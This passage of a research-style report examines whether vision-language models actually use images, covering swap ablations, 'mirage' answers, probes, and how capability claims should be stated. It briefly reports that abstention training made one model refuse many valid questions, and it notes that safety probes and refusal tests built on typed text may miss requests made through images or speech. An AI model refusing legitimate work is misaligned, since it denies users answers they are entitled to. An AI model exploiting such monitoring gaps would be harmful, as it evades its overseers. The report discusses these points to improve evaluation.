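A blank or missing image can itself cause errors, so Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, replaced each image with a real one from another question. They also swapped the questions while keeping the right images, and then swapped both. They used 23 multiple-choice tests and took the majority vote of three models with 8, 13 and 34 billion weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of the tests.

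| Test | Right image and question | Right question only | Right image only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (POPE) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| General visual questions in Chinese (MMBench) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |

Models need both the image and the question for POPE, whereas the right question alone is often enough for AI2D. On MMBench, the models usually found the right answer even with the wrong question, because the original answer options were still there. Given a picture of two animals and the options "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory", a model can guess what the question was. The third column therefore measures what a model can do with an image and the answer options, which are text.

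Only four of the 23 tests required both the image and the question overall, and even those four had shortcuts that the averages didn't show. In questions based on the COCO photo collection, accuracy on the relative position of objects was 54% when only the question was right, compared with 32% when both the question and the image were wrong. For counting, accuracy was 4%, compared with 22%, so the two results looked close to chance when averaged together.

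Larger models didn't necessarily make more use of images. On MMMU, accuracy rose from 42% with the smallest model to 49% with the largest, but accuracy with the wrong image also rose, from 35% to 42%, so having the right image added seven points for both. The larger model may only have become better at using the text, so the main scores alone don't show that it was better at visual reasoning.

#### Why training permits answers without images

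Ahmed and colleagues trace this behaviour to the training objective. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images, and show that the difference in their average error is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given the image V as well. The difference is the information the image adds. If "yes" and "no" are equally common answers, an image can add up to 1 bit. If 90% of the answers are "yes", it can add at most 0.47 bits, so training does less to make the model use the image.

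Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or unrelated images, so a model never learns to decline them. When Ahmed and colleagues added such questions to the training of ten models, the mirage rate on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The training sometimes made models too cautious. One model refused to answer 3.5% to 25% of questions with valid images across four runs.

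### What a circuit found in text is evidence for

Harding and Sharadin point out that behaviour alone can't always show what a model is doing, so some claims require looking inside it. But an internal explanation also depends on the inputs researchers used to find it. A circuit that accounts for a model's answers to typed sums may play no part in its answers to sums shown in images.

In Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, such a transfer worked for the components that process the question but not for those that process the content. The directions that Lin and colleagues computed from text worked much better in two audio models than in a third, so a successful transfer in one model is weak evidence that it will work in another.

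The same caution applies to a probe that monitors a model for, say, requests for dangerous instructions. If the probe was trained on typed requests, its accuracy on them doesn't show that it would recognise a photograph of a handwritten request. Researchers need to test the probe on pictures and recordings too.

A circuit found with images in the prompt may still be a text circuit if the model can answer from the words. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models were doing this even when they had received the image. They labelled an answer as a likely mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and as a genuine use of the image if the model, when not given the image, said that it needed one. To keep the wording similar, they compared answers to paraphrases of one question about one image.

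Across three tests, a linear probe distinguished the two types of answer 72% of the time in a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 61% of the time in a larger Qwen model, where guessing would score 50%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages can arise either because a model answers from patterns in the text or because it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They did not test this by changing the activations. Their labels are also uncertain, because a model could examine an image carefully and reach the answer it would have guessed anyway.

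A better way to find a circuit that uses images is to keep the words the same and patch between two pictures that require different answers. Any change in the answer must then come from information in the picture.

### What a capability claim should state

Developers' reports often support a narrower claim than the one a reader might take from them. Unlike most, Google DeepMind's report on Gemma 4 gives image scores at more than one token budget. A smaller budget lowered the 12B model's score far more on InfographicVQA than on MMMU Pro. In Asadi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the MMMU Pro questions correctly without seeing the images, compared with 76% when it saw them. An MMMU Pro score therefore partly measures what a model can do with text alone, which may explain why the smaller budget mattered less on that test. Its images may also need less detail.

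Comparisons over time are difficult too. Madaan and colleagues note that Google's evaluation of Gemini 1.5 included ChartQA, TextVQA and several other image tests that its evaluation of Gemini 2.5 omitted with little explanation. They ask developers to publish scores for the text alone, the image alone and random pairings of the two alongside the main result. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish test for vision-language models, includes runs without the image and others without the question. Likewise, if a developer has only tested whether a model refuses typed requests, the result shouldn't be presented as covering requests made through speech or images.

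Anyone claiming that a model is better than people also needs to explain how the people took the test. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 66.9% when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only six beat the second. The first score doesn't show that people lack the ability to see, and a model's score under one set of conditions calls for the same caution.

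A useful claim about Qwen3-VL-8B might be that it solves 94% of a set of arithmetic word problems given as text, 31% given as pictures, and 95% when it transcribes the pictures first. This specifies the weights, task, format and procedure, and shows that the low score isn't due to an inability to read or calculate. If the questions were about photographs, the claim would also have to include the model's score with the photographs swapped and the score expected from guessing.
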